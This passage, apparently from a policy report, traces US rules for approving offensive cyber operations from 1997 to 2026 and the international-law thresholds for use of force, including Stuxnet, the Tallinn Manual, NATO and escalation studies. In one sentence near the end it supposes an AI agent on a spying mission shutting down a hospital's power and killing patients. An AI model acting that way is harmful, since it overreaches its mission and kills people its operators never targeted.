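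Gates had asked for a finding, but Congress now classes secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, so a president might be able to run a similar sabotage operation through Cyber Command without one.

Other questions from the Situation Room have not been settled, at least in public. The journalist Fred Kaplan said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Dark Territory* event that Gates asked his lawyers when a cyberattack becomes an act of war. Kaplan said they took two years to reply that it might under certain circumstances. Near the start of the Trump administration, Sanger wrote that the Pentagon had avoided saying publicly which targets were legitimate, and he asked whether a central bank or a power grid could be one.

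The closest thing to a rule for an escaped weapon came 16 years after the meeting, in the August 2026 memorandum on private companies and foreign criminals. It requires companies to report only the gravest outcomes, so they would not have to report a worm that spread around the world but damaged nothing.

No published American rule appears to cover what happened between the two allies either. The United States was running a weapon that its partner could alter, and the president's advisers could not tell him whether Americans had helped alter it. Two years later, Sanger still could not find out who had introduced the error.

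## US approval authority from 1997 to 2026

Bush and Obama personally approved the main steps of the Olympic Games cyber operation. Until 2018, the United States approved most significant cyberattacks in much the same way. Since then, officials have argued over how far down the chain of command they can safely delegate the decision.

Presidents signed five documents on approval authority for cyber operations between 2002 and 2026, and Congress passed three provisions. The table shows the time elapsed since 3 March 1997, when the Secretary of Defense authorized the NSA to develop network attacks.

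| Date | Document | Time since March 1997 | Who could approve an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | NSPD-16 | 5 years 4 months | the president, as before |
| July 2004 | NSPD-38 | 7 years 4 months | secret, but apparently still the president |
| December 2011 | Section 954 | 14 years 9 months | unclear: "upon direction by the President" |
| October 2012 | PPD-20 | 15 years 7 months | the president if serious consequences were likely, otherwise a department head |
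| August 2018 | NSPM-13, sections 1632 and 1642 | 21 years 5 months | the Secretary of Defense, within limits the president sets |
| August 2026 | Memorandum on private firms | 29 years 5 months | two officials, for operations against foreign criminals |

### Two secret directives

NSPD-16 did not change anyone's authority. The military's network-attack unit worked "at the direction of the president" both before and after July 2002. Bush had only told officials to write national guidance, which a Washington Post report circulated by McCullagh compared to the doctrine for nuclear weapons. The comparison lasted, and according to DefenseScoop's *Are DOD's rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?*, officials used to treat offensive cyber operations like nuclear weapons in requiring the president's approval, because they feared escalation and unintended damage.

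According to the historian Michael Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, the Clinton administration merged a defensive task force with the military's few attack planners under Space Command in 2000. The merged unit moved to Strategic Command in 2002. In 2004 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld split it in two and put the director of the NSA in charge of the half that planned attacks. President Bush signed NSPD-38 the same year.

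The text of NSPD-38 is still secret. Its drafters had a separate term for the gravest operations, so they were already singling these out for special treatment. General Alexander's answers to the Senate in 2010, while the directive was in force, suggest that every attack still needed the president's order.

### What PPD-20 asked for

PPD-20 is the only one of the four military directives that outsiders can read at length, because it was leaked. It required presidential approval for any operation that met its "significant consequences" test, whether the purpose was spying, defence or attack. The test also applied to law-enforcement hacking, which the directive otherwise exempted.

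The text of the directive was looser than what Alexander had described two years earlier. A department head could approve an attack without asking the president if the department already had the legal authority and the head judged that the attack would not have serious consequences. In practice, other parts of the directive required higher-level approval in many such cases.

Suppose Cyber Command wanted to take a propaganda website offline for a weekend, and the site ran on a rented server in Germany. The operation would cause no deaths or damage, but its effect would occur in Germany, so the United States had to ask the German government first, which might give the operation away. The 2016 operation against the Islamic State's media raised much the same problem. Outside an approved military campaign or self-defence, planners could skip that step only if the president found, on the recommendation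 of the Deputies Committee (the departments' second-ranking officials), that the operation met "a high threshold of need". They also had to coordinate with the State Department and the CIA's station chief in Germany. If the Germans were likely to react angrily, that could itself be a serious foreign-policy consequence, which required the president's approval anyway.

Disagreements went first to a new working group on cyber operations, then to a more senior interagency committee, then to the deputies, and finally to the heads of departments. The criteria for these discussions included lost intelligence, retaliation, the stability of the internet, and whether an American operation would help to establish "unwelcome norms of international behavior". These were sensible concerns, but almost any department could find grounds for an objection among them, and the directive set no deadline for resolving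 one.

The defence secretary's emergency power applied only if significant consequences were unlikely, and such consequences were what normally made the president's approval necessary. The power therefore mainly let the secretary act quickly inside the United States, where any cyber effect, however small, usually required the president's approval.

The drafters expected some loosening. They gave officials six months to propose a framework that would include "levels of delegation". They also wanted policy decisions to be broad enough to guide later proposals with the same risks, so that single approvals could have served as precedents. No public record shows that either happened. The White House's public summary of the directive, which Warner quotes, emphasised restraint and taking "the least action necessary to mitigate threats". The secret text also told the defence secretary and the intelligence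 chiefs to draw up a plan of foreign systems that the United States should be able to attack.

### When is a secret cyberattack a covert action?

While the White House was writing directives, government lawyers were separately arguing about covert action, and the outcome could also mean that an operation needed the president's approval. The clearest account is law professor Robert Chesney's *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (2020).

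In 1974 Congress barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president had first made what became known as a finding. Congress wanted to stop presidents from claiming they had not known about such operations. Chesney argues that a president who must take personal responsibility has a selfish reason to stop bad ideas early, and administrations built a vetting process around that incentive.

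Congress later defined covert action by what an operation does rather than by who carries it out. The definition works in two steps:

- An operation by any part of the government is covert if it aims to influence events abroad and the American role is meant to stay hidden.
- It then drops out of the category if an exception applies. One exception covers activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, and another covers "traditional" military activities.

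A military team might want to wipe a server used by foreign hackers without revealing that Americans did it. The intelligence exception covers the team while it is only watching the server. Once the team decides to wipe the server, the operation meets the first step of the covert action test, and only the military exception can exempt it. If that exception doesn't apply, the team needs a written finding, and the administration has to inform the intelligence committees of Congress. An executive order also assigns covert action to the CIA by default, so the president would have to assign the job specifically to the military.

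Lawyers disagreed over the word "traditional". Some asked whether cyberattacks resembled the things armies had long done. Others relied on a compromise that Congress and the first Bush administration had reached when they wrote the exception. Under that reading, an operation qualified if service members commanded and carried it out, and if hostilities were under way or top leaders had approved planning for them. This second test is easier to apply, but it doesn't settle much in peacetime, when a team wiping a hacker's server may have trouble identifying any hostilities being planned for.

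Congress tried to end the dispute in December 2011 with section 954 of the annual defence authorization act. The members who negotiated the final bill wrote in their report that there was little precedent for what counted as traditional military activity in cyberspace, and that secret attacks were sometimes the most effective option. They left this explanation out of the statute, which subjected offensive cyber operations to the same "policy principles and legal regimes" as ordinary weapons. Only an insider would have recognised that as an answer to the covert-action question. The phrase "upon direction by the President" made things worse, because it could be read as requiring the president's approval for each operation.

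So the argument went on for another six years and eight months. The negotiators of the 2018 act wrote in their report that, as a result, the Pentagon could propose cyber effects outside war zones only if it was willing to cause them openly, from computers that others could trace to the United States. They saw no reason to allow secret military operations on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in cyberspace, and complained that the executive branch had "squandered years in interagency deliberations".

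That complaint is only partly fair. The lawyers did spend years on a question that Congress thought simple, but Congress prolonged the dispute by leaving the answer out of the 2011 statute. The negotiators also took the Pentagon's side. Officials at the State Department or the CIA may have seen those years as a successful defence of the rule that a president should sign off on secret operations.

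### The two provisions of 2018

Section 1632 of the 2018 act settled the dispute by classifying any "clandestine" military operation in cyberspace as traditional military activity. In military usage, a clandestine operation is one meant to go unnoticed, but the dispute had been over operations that the government would deny. Congress therefore defined "clandestine" to cover both.

To qualify under Section 1632, an operation needs authorization from the president or the Secretary of Defense. This is a weaker requirement than a finding, since the secretary alone can give the authorization and nothing has to be in writing. Chesney points out that it may also lose the benefit of a finding, because the secretary's approval doesn't put the White House's reputation at stake or guarantee that anyone outside the military has a say. The section also lists the purposes an operation may serve, but one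 of them is whatever the president or secretary directs, so the list seems to exclude nothing.

Section 1642 concerns whether the president needs approval from Congress. Two older laws, passed for the wars against al-Qaeda and in Iraq, already covered cyber operations against the Islamic State. Section 1642 adds advance permission for operations against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If any of them is running "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace, including attempts to influence American elections, Cyber Command may take proportionate action in foreign networks to disrupt it. The president and the defence secretary, or the people they deputise, must determine that the conditions hold.

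Presidents probably didn't need this permission. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, holds that a president needs Congress only for something that amounts to "war", and it judges this largely by the danger to American troops. That danger is very low for hackers working from Maryland. For the same reason, cyber operations on their own don't start the 60-day clock of the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without Congress. Chesney notes that this reasoning is growing weaker as more weapons work at a distance. The test also fits poorly if the main concern is escalation, because an attack can start a war even when the attackers are safe.

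In 2020, Chesney found no American law that flatly forbids a particular cyber act, such as planting malware in another country's power grid. The statutes specify who must approve an operation and who must be informed, but what the operation may do depends on policy and the general law of war.

### Delegation under NSPM-13

NSPM-13 replaced PPD-20 in August 2018, the same month sections 1632 and 1642 became law. Its text is still classified, so the best descriptions come from officials who have worked with it. The Pentagon's general counsel said in March 2020 that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations, MeriTalk reported. Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's senior lawyer, wrote in a 2021 paper quoted by DefenseScoop that it also made the official who receives this power responsible for coordinating with other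 agencies, a job previously done by the president's National Security Council.

This second change may matter more than the first. Under PPD-20, a State Department official who opposed an operation could escalate it to the deputies and possibly to the president. Under NSPM-13, State would presumably still hear about the operation and could still object, but the department that wants to carry it out decides how to handle the objection.

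Under a reporting rule that Congress passed in late 2019, the defence secretary must tell the armed services committees within 15 days when the president delegates a cyber power. The secretary must also notify them within 15 days of using that power to approve a "concept of operations", and must give the objectives, the countries and the activities planned. The rule suggests that the president delegates a defined power and the secretary then approves whole plans under it, rather than single attacks.

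In February 2019 the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, along with the leaders of its subcommittee covering cyber operations, wrote to the president asking for the documents. Months later they still had not received them, and Congress put a demand for the memorandum into the defence act that Trump signed in December 2019. Representative Jim Langevin, one of the four who signed the letter, said the administration took over 17 months to provide what Congress needed for oversight. That puts the date at January 2020 or later, almost 23 years after the 1997 delegation. Langevin, who had been one of the members pressing hardest to see the text, was reassured by it and said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". Nobody outside the government can check that judgement.

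Congress also receives quarterly briefings from the secretary, and a 2017 law requires written notice within 48 hours of any sensitive military cyber operation, meaning one intended to have effects abroad outside a zone of hostilities. These reports come after the fact, so they don't give Congress a veto.

### Ten times the ability

The best-known claim about NSPM-13's effect comes from a Senate hearing on 9 April 2025, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on United States Cyber Command* (2025). The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, called the memorandum "very successful" and asked how large its successes had been. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, replied that it had "increased our ability to execute cyber operations tenfold".

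Hartman didn't say what the ability had been before, or how one counts it. It could mean ten times as many operations, or approvals in a tenth of the time. If it means the number of operations, the starting point was low, since the military conducted very few before 2018, according to DefenseScoop. A command that goes from three operations a year to thirty has multiplied its output by ten and is still not very busy. (Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) gives a far larger total, but the command's missions include a lot of defensive work on allies' networks, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.)

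NSPM-13 was one of several changes in 2018. Cyber Command's teams reached full strength in May, and Congress removed the covert-action obstacle in August. No published figure separates the effects of these two changes from the effect of the delegation.

Some experts told DefenseScoop that the main limit was a lack of clear authority before 2018 and a lack of trained people afterwards. This fits Hartman's testimony that the force had only in the past year reached 80 per cent of its staffing and 70 per cent of its training for the first time. The evidence that approval used to be a bottleneck is fairly good, but the number ten doesn't mean much. Langevin asked in 2020 for measures of success beyond counting operations, and none has appeared in public.

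### The argument over looser approval

The Biden administration opened a review of NSPM-13 soon after taking office. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, the National Security Council reportedly pushed for the review, arguing that the military needs White House approval to deploy any other weapon outside an existing combat situation. DefenseScoop's sources described the review as an effort by former Obama White House officials to roll back the Trump rules. Whatever the review changed, NSPM-13 was still in use when Hartman praised it in 2025.

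By 2025 the pressure had shifted towards loosening the rules. In May Katherine Sutton, Trump's nominee to run cyber policy at the Pentagon, told senators it was time to "reevaluate" both NSPM-13 and the 2018 definition of traditional military activity, because attacks were getting faster and AI would speed them up further. In June Representative Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee on cyber forces, urged the defence secretary to review the rules of engagement, which he believed were "holding us back" against China. Neither named an operation that a slow approval had spoiled, though they could hardly have done so in an open hearing.

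A former military cyber official told DefenseScoop that Cyber Command works around the clock but most civilian officials do not. If a target appears on a Saturday night and the command wants to consult other agencies, it must either wait until officials return to work or go ahead without following the framework. This is a good argument for paying some officials to work weekends, but a weaker one for removing them from the decision.

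Corn's more basic objection is that officials who can block an operation indefinitely without answering for the consequences have in effect taken the decision away from the person who is supposed to make it. When a committee delays an operation until it is abandoned, nobody holds a hearing about it. Corn isn't against consultation, but thinks it should inform a decision and end in one.

Tom Wingfield, a senior Pentagon cyber official from 2019 to 2021, tied the amount of oversight to three technical abilities: knowing what to hit, having a way to hit it, and keeping the damage from spreading. As each improves, an operation needs less oversight, or "fewer packing peanuts" around it. On this view, Stuxnet's escape in 2010 would justify heavy supervision then but not necessarily now, and approval rules should tighten again if a new kind of tool makes damage harder to contain.

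The other side has two main arguments besides the National Security Council's. One is Chesney's, that requiring a finding makes presidents careful because they will have to take responsibility for the decision. Chesney admits that the process is slower and may block some good ideas. The other is the risk of escalation, the fear behind the nuclear comparison. That fear has so far proved exaggerated. In 2018 Cyber Command disrupted the network of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that had spread propaganda in the 2016 election. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States launched a cyberattack on Iranian targets instead of the missile strikes that the White House was reportedly considering. Neither operation led to a war. But these are a few cases that the government was willing to discuss, and operations that went badly are less likely to become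 public.

The National Security Council's argument is weaker than it sounds. American commanders already have standing permission to defend themselves with force, and a captain whose ship comes under fire doesn't call the White House first. Corn makes this comparison but explains that it is less clear in cyberspace, because international law doesn't settle which acts are equivalent to being fired on. If Chinese hackers hiding in an American power company's network are more like spies, then breaking into their computers to wipe them is the first hostile act, and it seems reasonable to ask the president. If they are more like soldiers taking up firing positions, it makes sense to let commanders respond without asking.

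Senator Angus King suggested at the April 2025 hearing that both sides of the debate over delegation might be arguing about the wrong thing, because the United States had the capacity to retaliate but lacked the will and a doctrine that its adversaries knew about. He complained that China had faced no consequences for the hacking by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. Hartman answered that being able to watch such hackers and build defences against them was itself an advantage, which is a reason not to strike back even when it is allowed. If the reluctance comes from the top, delegating the decision helps only if the people below are more willing to act, which is what critics of delegation fear.

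### Is NSPM-13 still in force?

Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the plans, that the White House meant to re-examine the existing approval policy as part of a new cyber strategy. The plans were fluid, and no replacement has surfaced since, so the policy apparently remains in force as of early December 2026. In January 2026 General Joshua Rudd, in *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, listed making sure that Cyber Command had "the authorities necessary to counter our key adversaries" among the challenges for its next commander. Three months later Sutton (2026), in *On CYBERCOM Posture*, told the House that a purely defensive posture was no longer sufficient and that her office was writing a new strategy, but she didn't announce any change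 to the approval process.

Trump restarted the numbering of memoranda in his second term. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), signed in June, cancelled two older documents on protecting the government's most sensitive networks. A second-term memorandum numbered 13 would be a different document from the one signed in 2018. Trump may also have replaced the 2018 memorandum in secret, since the public learned about NSPD-38 only after Obama had cancelled it.

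NSPM-13, dated August 2018, has outlasted two changes of president, in 2021 and 2025, if nothing has replaced it. That makes it a settled rule, at least if Biden's review left its substance alone, but nobody could have called it settled before 2021, almost 24 years after the 1997 delegation. NSPD-38 may have been the first settled rule, because it stayed in force for nearly four years under Obama. If it counts, the lag was a little over seven years and the later changes were revisions. The argument against counting it is that Obama's review had found a mismatch between policy and capability, and officials were already working on the problem when Alexander testified in 2010.

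### Companies with permission to attack

The White House memorandum of August 2026 gives approval power to officials outside the military and brings in private companies to carry out the operations. Until then, an American company that broke into a criminal's server was probably committing a crime under the main federal anti-hacking law. The memorandum avoids this problem by having vetted companies act for the government, under its control and legal authority. The program belongs to the National Coordination Center, part of a Homeland Security task force.

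The program's two directors, from Justice and Homeland Security, may approve anything short of a "Critical Outcome" without approval from the president or any cabinet secretary. This delegates more authority than the earlier rules did. PPD-20 required presidential approval for law-enforcement hacking likely to have significant consequences, and section 1632 requires approval from at least the defence secretary for secret military operations.

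In *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the White House supported its case by citing the more than $20.8 billion that American consumers reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. It also said that "outdated frameworks" had let the gangs thrive.

Participating companies can propose operations themselves. For example, a company may sign a contract with a bank, receive the bank's data on a gang that is robbing its customers, and propose an operation against that gang. The company must disclose the contract to the center. If an operation would target an American or raise constitutional questions, the Justice Department reviews it before the directors approve it, so that the government can get a court's permission if necessary. The two departments may also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits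 if it breaks its contract, though this would do little to deter a large security firm.

Once an operation has begun, a company must report a likely Critical Outcome. It must also stop and tell the center immediately if it discovers that it has gone beyond what the directors approved, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States. On a plain reading, this second duty would cover a worm that escaped as Stuxnet did, even if it damaged nothing.

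A group is a permitted target unless it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under that government's direction, so a gang that takes only some of its orders from a foreign intelligence service still qualifies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reads the definition as broad enough to include criminals who receive state support. This breadth worries people who fear escalation, because the foreign government may not see an attack on such a group as police work.

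It is not yet clear how many companies will take part. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* judged that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds. The lawyers Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, found that it raises novel questions for participants. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at the companies big enough to make a difference will accept undefined legal and operational risks. The directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to write the operating procedures, and their first report on the program is due by 8 February 2027. The memorandum does not exclude operations by AI agents, as Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* pointed out.

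The covert-action dispute could return over law enforcement. The statute that exempts traditional military activities has a similar exception for traditional law enforcement, but hiring companies to wipe servers abroad for the Justice Department does not seem traditional. Congress fixed the problem for the military by rewriting the definition in section 1632, but that section covers only military operations.

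Even if the lawyers agree that no finding is necessary, the two directors still have to decide whether each proposal is likely to amount to a use of force. Neither department has much experience with that question, and the governments that have studied it longer don't agree on the answer.

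## When a cyber operation counts as force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force but doesn't define it. Governments have agreed mainly on what the term excludes. They rejected counting economic pressure as force at the San Francisco conference of 1945, and again in 1970. Article 51, on self-defence, doesn't define "armed attack" either. Neither article mentions computers, so lawyers had to work out how to apply them to cyber operations.

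### The effects test

By November 1999, when they finished the second edition of *An Assessment of International Legal Issues in Information Operations*, US Department of Defense lawyers had largely worked out when a cyber operation counts as force. They expected governments to care more about a network attack's consequences than its mechanism. If an attacker shut down a country's air traffic control, banks and utilities and opened several dams, killing many civilians, they thought perhaps nobody would object when the victim called it an armed attack. Merely breaking into an unclassified system would not qualify. They also dismissed the question of whether a network attack is an "act of war", because the UN Charter doesn't use that term.

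That was two years and eight months after the NSA got permission to develop network attacks, and almost six years before the date of fast16, the earliest sabotage program in this history. On this subject, then, the legal thinking came before any known use, but it was only one department's advice, and the lawyers admitted that they could not be certain how other countries would see the matter. Michael Schmitt, who later led the Tallinn Manual project, recalls in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* that the September 2001 attacks and the wars that followed drew international lawyers away from the subject. They returned to it after 2007, when cyberattacks, mostly launched from Russian territory, hit Estonia.

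The US government gave its public answer on 18 September 2012. In *International Law in Cyberspace*, a speech to a Cyber Command conference, Koh (2012) set out the position of the State Department, where he was legal adviser. Other agencies had cleared the text, so Schmitt (2012) read it as the view of the whole government. Under Koh's test, a cyberattack is a use of force if it does the kind of physical damage that a bomb or missile would do. The usual examples are a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a town, and planes that crash because someone has disabled air traffic control. Koh conceded that other operations have no clear physical parallel, and left those unresolved.

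The Tallinn experts had finished their text that July, and published it in March 2013. Under their rule, a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as force. They borrowed the phrase from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, where the court had used it only for armed attacks. A second edition followed in 2017 and kept the same test for force. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, explains that this edition covers a much broader range of operations, including those in peacetime.

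The Pentagon put the test into its Law of War Manual in June 2015. The manual's chapter *Cyber Operations* (US Department of Defense, 2015) repeats Koh's three examples and adds that crippling a military's logistics might also count as force.

This last example complicates the fuel operation, in which an American team freezes a foreign army's delivery schedules for 48 hours. The operation breaks nothing, and planners would choose it partly because they can undo it. But the 1999 lawyers had described almost the same case, corrupted data in the systems that manage a military's fuel, as a serious threat to a nation's security. Stopping the tankers for two quiet days probably wouldn't cripple the army, but stopping them on the eve of an invasion might, and the operation would then be a use of force by the Pentagon's own account, even though it is reversible.

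### Stuxnet under the test

For cases like this, the experts used a list of factors that Schmitt first proposed in 1999. The factors are meant to predict how other governments will judge an operation, and are not legal criteria. Severity matters most. The table paraphrases the experts' questions and answers them for Stuxnet, based on reporting by David Sanger and others.

| Factor | What it asks | Stuxnet |
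|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm was there? | About 1,000 ruined centrifuges, no known deaths |
| Immediacy | How soon did the harm appear? | Slowly, in small attacks over many months |
| Directness | Did the act itself cause the harm? | Yes, the code changed the motors' speed and the rotors failed |
| Invasiveness | Did it break into a secure system? | Yes, a plant with no internet connection |
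| Measurability | Can anyone count the effects? | Partly, since outsiders counted replaced machines but Iran could not find the cause |
| Military character | Were armed forces involved? | Yes on the attacking side, though the target was a uranium plant |
| State involvement | How close was the state to it? | Very close, according to officials who would not give their names |
| Presumptive legality | Does the law usually permit such acts? | It doesn't forbid spying as such, but breaking the machines is another matter |

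Only immediacy clearly weighs against calling Stuxnet a use of force. The experts didn't need the other factors, because they considered physical damage above a trivial level enough to make an operation a use of force. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that they agreed unanimously that Stuxnet met that standard.

Under an effects test, fast16 would be much harder to call force. It made weapons engineers' simulations return false results but broke no equipment, though it may have delayed a bomb programme as much as the broken centrifuges did. The factors strengthen the case a little, since the program was invasive and built for a military target, but severity matters most and there was no visible damage.

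The experts split over whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack. Some thought that the damage to the centrifuges was enough. In the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, the group agreed that any use of force that damages or destroys property is grave enough to be an armed attack, but they also thought the law unclear on how much damage is required. If Stuxnet was an armed attack, Iran could lawfully have replied with force, including bombs, as long as the reply was necessary to stop further attacks and proportionate to that aim. If it was only a use of force, most of the experts would have limited Iran to milder measures.

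The experts who considered the operation an armed attack allowed that the attackers might have been acting in self-defence before Iran struck. Most of the group accepted that a state may act first if its enemy is clearly committed to attacking and the state would lose its chance to defend itself by waiting. They ruled out strikes on a country that lacks the means or the intent to attack. Iran had no nuclear weapon, so self-defence would have been difficult to argue. The United States and Israel have not had to make that argument, because neither has acknowledged the operation.

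James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the newspaper that the experts were "writing way ahead of practice" and that a cyberattack would generally not be an act of force. He had a point, since by 2012 no government had publicly called any cyber incident an armed attack. But Stuxnet weakens his case, because it damaged equipment.

### A gap that Washington doesn't recognise

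Most governments therefore recognize a gap between a use of force and an armed attack, in which a victim of illegal force has no right to respond with force. The United States has long held that no such gap exists. Koh repeated this position in 2012, and the Pentagon included it in its Law of War Manual in 2015. Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual* identifies this as the point on which the American lawyers and the Tallinn experts disagree. Schmitt considers the American view less supportable.

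The American view that any use of force can justify self-defense gives American presidents more room to respond, but it gives other states the same room. If a cyber operation that freezes an army's fuel supply counts as force, then under the American view that army could respond with missiles, limited only by necessity and proportionality. Under the majority view it probably could not. An American planner assessing an operation's risk should judge the target's right to respond by the American threshold too, and assume that the target knows that threshold.

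The experts also disagreed about whether a cyberattack that causes great harm but no physical damage can be an armed attack. Their example was one that makes a major stock exchange crash. Some would not count financial loss as damage, while others thought the catastrophic effects were enough. France said in 2019 that significant economic damage can make a cyberattack an armed attack, and Schmitt considers it the first state to have said so unequivocally. Most governments have not addressed the question.

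The experts considered a state that breaks into another's network to spy and unexpectedly wrecks it. A majority thought this could still be an armed attack, because only scale and effects count, not intent. *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2025) describes a panel of lawyers who discussed wartime cyber operations that use AI. They concluded that the legal analysis of an attack depends on its consequences, so AI may make no difference to it. If an AI agent on a spying mission shut down a hospital's power and patients died, lawyers for the victim state who followed the majority could treat this much as they would a deliberate attack.

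### Below force

An operation that does not count as force can still be illegal. International law forbids a state from intervening coercively in matters that another state is free to decide for itself, such as its choice of government. In the Tallinn experts' view, shutting down one party's online services on the eve of an election would be coercive, but stealing a ministry's emails would not, even if the thieves had to crack passwords.

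Many cyber operations fall between spying and coercion, and the argument over them is about sovereignty. Koh's careful statement that states "must take into account" one another's sovereignty doesn't tell a planner whether wiping a hacker's server in another country, without that country's consent, breaks the law. The 2017 manual treats sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can violate. The CyberWire's *International Law and Conflict in Cyberspace* reports a 2017 debate in which one speaker called sovereignty only a principle and wanted a threshold based on harm. Liis Vihul, who had managed the Tallinn project, answered that sovereignty was a red line. She argued that North Korea had violated American sovereignty if it was behind the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures.

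The answer affects what a victim may do in return under the law on **countermeasures**, which are acts that would normally be illegal but become lawful as a response to another state's illegal act. In 1978, a tribunal ruled that the United States had been entitled to suspend French flights into Los Angeles after France suspended American flights into Paris. A countermeasure has to be proportionate and aimed at the state responsible, so the victim must know which state that is. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a countermeasure could not itself amount to force. A state can always do something unfriendly but legal instead, without justifying it. During the attacks of 2007, Estonian banks cut off some services to Russian internet addresses.

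Suppose Russian hackers have broken into an American water company and remain in its network without disrupting it. If sovereignty is a rule, Russia has probably broken it, and the United States may take countermeasures against the hackers' servers in Russia. But it may not enter those servers before Russia has done anything illegal, just to find out what Russia is planning. If sovereignty is only a principle, neither break-in is illegal, and the United States does not need to justify its own as a countermeasure.

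In 2018 U.S. Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of "persistent engagement", and that September the Defense Department told its forces in its cyber strategy to "defend forward", which meant stopping malicious activity at its source even when it was well below armed conflict. Until then the government had mostly waited for an intrusion before considering a response. Under the new doctrine, American teams stay in constant contact with their adversaries. They enter the networks that foreign hackers use, study the tools there and disrupt operations before they reach the United States. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett had supplied much of the reasoning in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), where they argued that a country that waits in order to deter attacks gives up the initiative, because networks are always connected.

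In a March 2020 speech, about 18 months after the doctrine took effect, the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said he saw too little consistent state practice to conclude that international law generally forbids cyber operations on another state's territory without its consent. International custom develops partly from what states do and regard as lawful, so the operations themselves may help to settle the question in Washington's favour. They could also provoke protests that settle it the other way. The Pentagon's manual doesn't clarify the question. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* points out that when officials revised the manual in July 2023, they left the cyber chapter unchanged, down to the citations.

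### NATO's collective threshold

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. In 2007, hackers knocked out government, media and bank networks in Estonia, a NATO member. Schmitt recalls that the allies' lawyers were unprepared to say whether this was an armed attack. Estonia did not call it one.

More than seven years later, in September 2014, NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* set out the allies' public position. It affirmed that a cyberattack could harm a modern society as much as a conventional attack, and that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, would decide "on a case-by-case basis" when one would trigger Article 5. Sorin Ducaru, a senior NATO official, defended the vagueness in Breaking Defense's *NATO's Hews to Strategic Ambiguity on Cyber Deterrence* (2014), saying that Article 5 was never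 designed to have a set threshold. The allies had invoked it only once, after the September 2001 attacks, which NATO's founders had never imagined.

The allies agreed on who decides whether a cyber operation counts as force, and that it can, but not on how much harm it takes. President Obama had handled Stuxnet the same way. Leaving the threshold undefined keeps attackers from operating just below it, but it also means Estonia can't be sure where it is.

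At their Brussels summit in June 2021, the NATO allies added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack (The Register, 2021). NATO had not said this before, according to The Stack's *Cumulative cyber activities could be considered an armed attack, warns NATO*. The Tallinn experts had reached much the same view nine years earlier, but only for incidents that are related, come from one attacker or several working together, and have the combined scale of an armed attack. An intelligence service that disables ten hospitals might meet those conditions, but ten criminal gangs acting separately would not, even if each disabled a hospital in the same month. The Brussels statement has no such conditions, and in 2022 Schmitt still listed whether attacks can be added together among the unsettled questions.

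### Do cyber operations escalate?

These thresholds determine when a victim may legally hit back, but not whether it will. For years, the fear that victims would hit back was the main reason for requiring the president to approve cyber operations.

The evidence from real incidents is fairly reassuring. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, 2014) collected the known cyber incidents between pairs of hostile states. It found incidents in only 20 of 126 active rivalries, and they were limited in size and frequency. The data leave out undetected incidents and end well before the American doctrine of 2018.

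Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017) compares strategic wargames that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. Players were reluctant to launch cyberattacks before armed conflict began because they thought them escalatory, yet they showed little interest in retaliating when they suffered cyberattacks themselves. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), by Schneider and Sarah Kreps, reports a survey experiment on the American public. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the effects were the same. Ordinary people seem to care about the means of an attack as well as its consequences, whereas the effects test assumes that only the consequences matter.

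A later and larger game gives more cause for worry. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer put 580 players through a crisis between nuclear powers for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Players who feared that their own nuclear command systems could be hacked did not rush to fire first, but they were drawn towards delegating launch authority in advance or automating it. Confidence in a cyber weapon against the other side's systems also encouraged players to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively.

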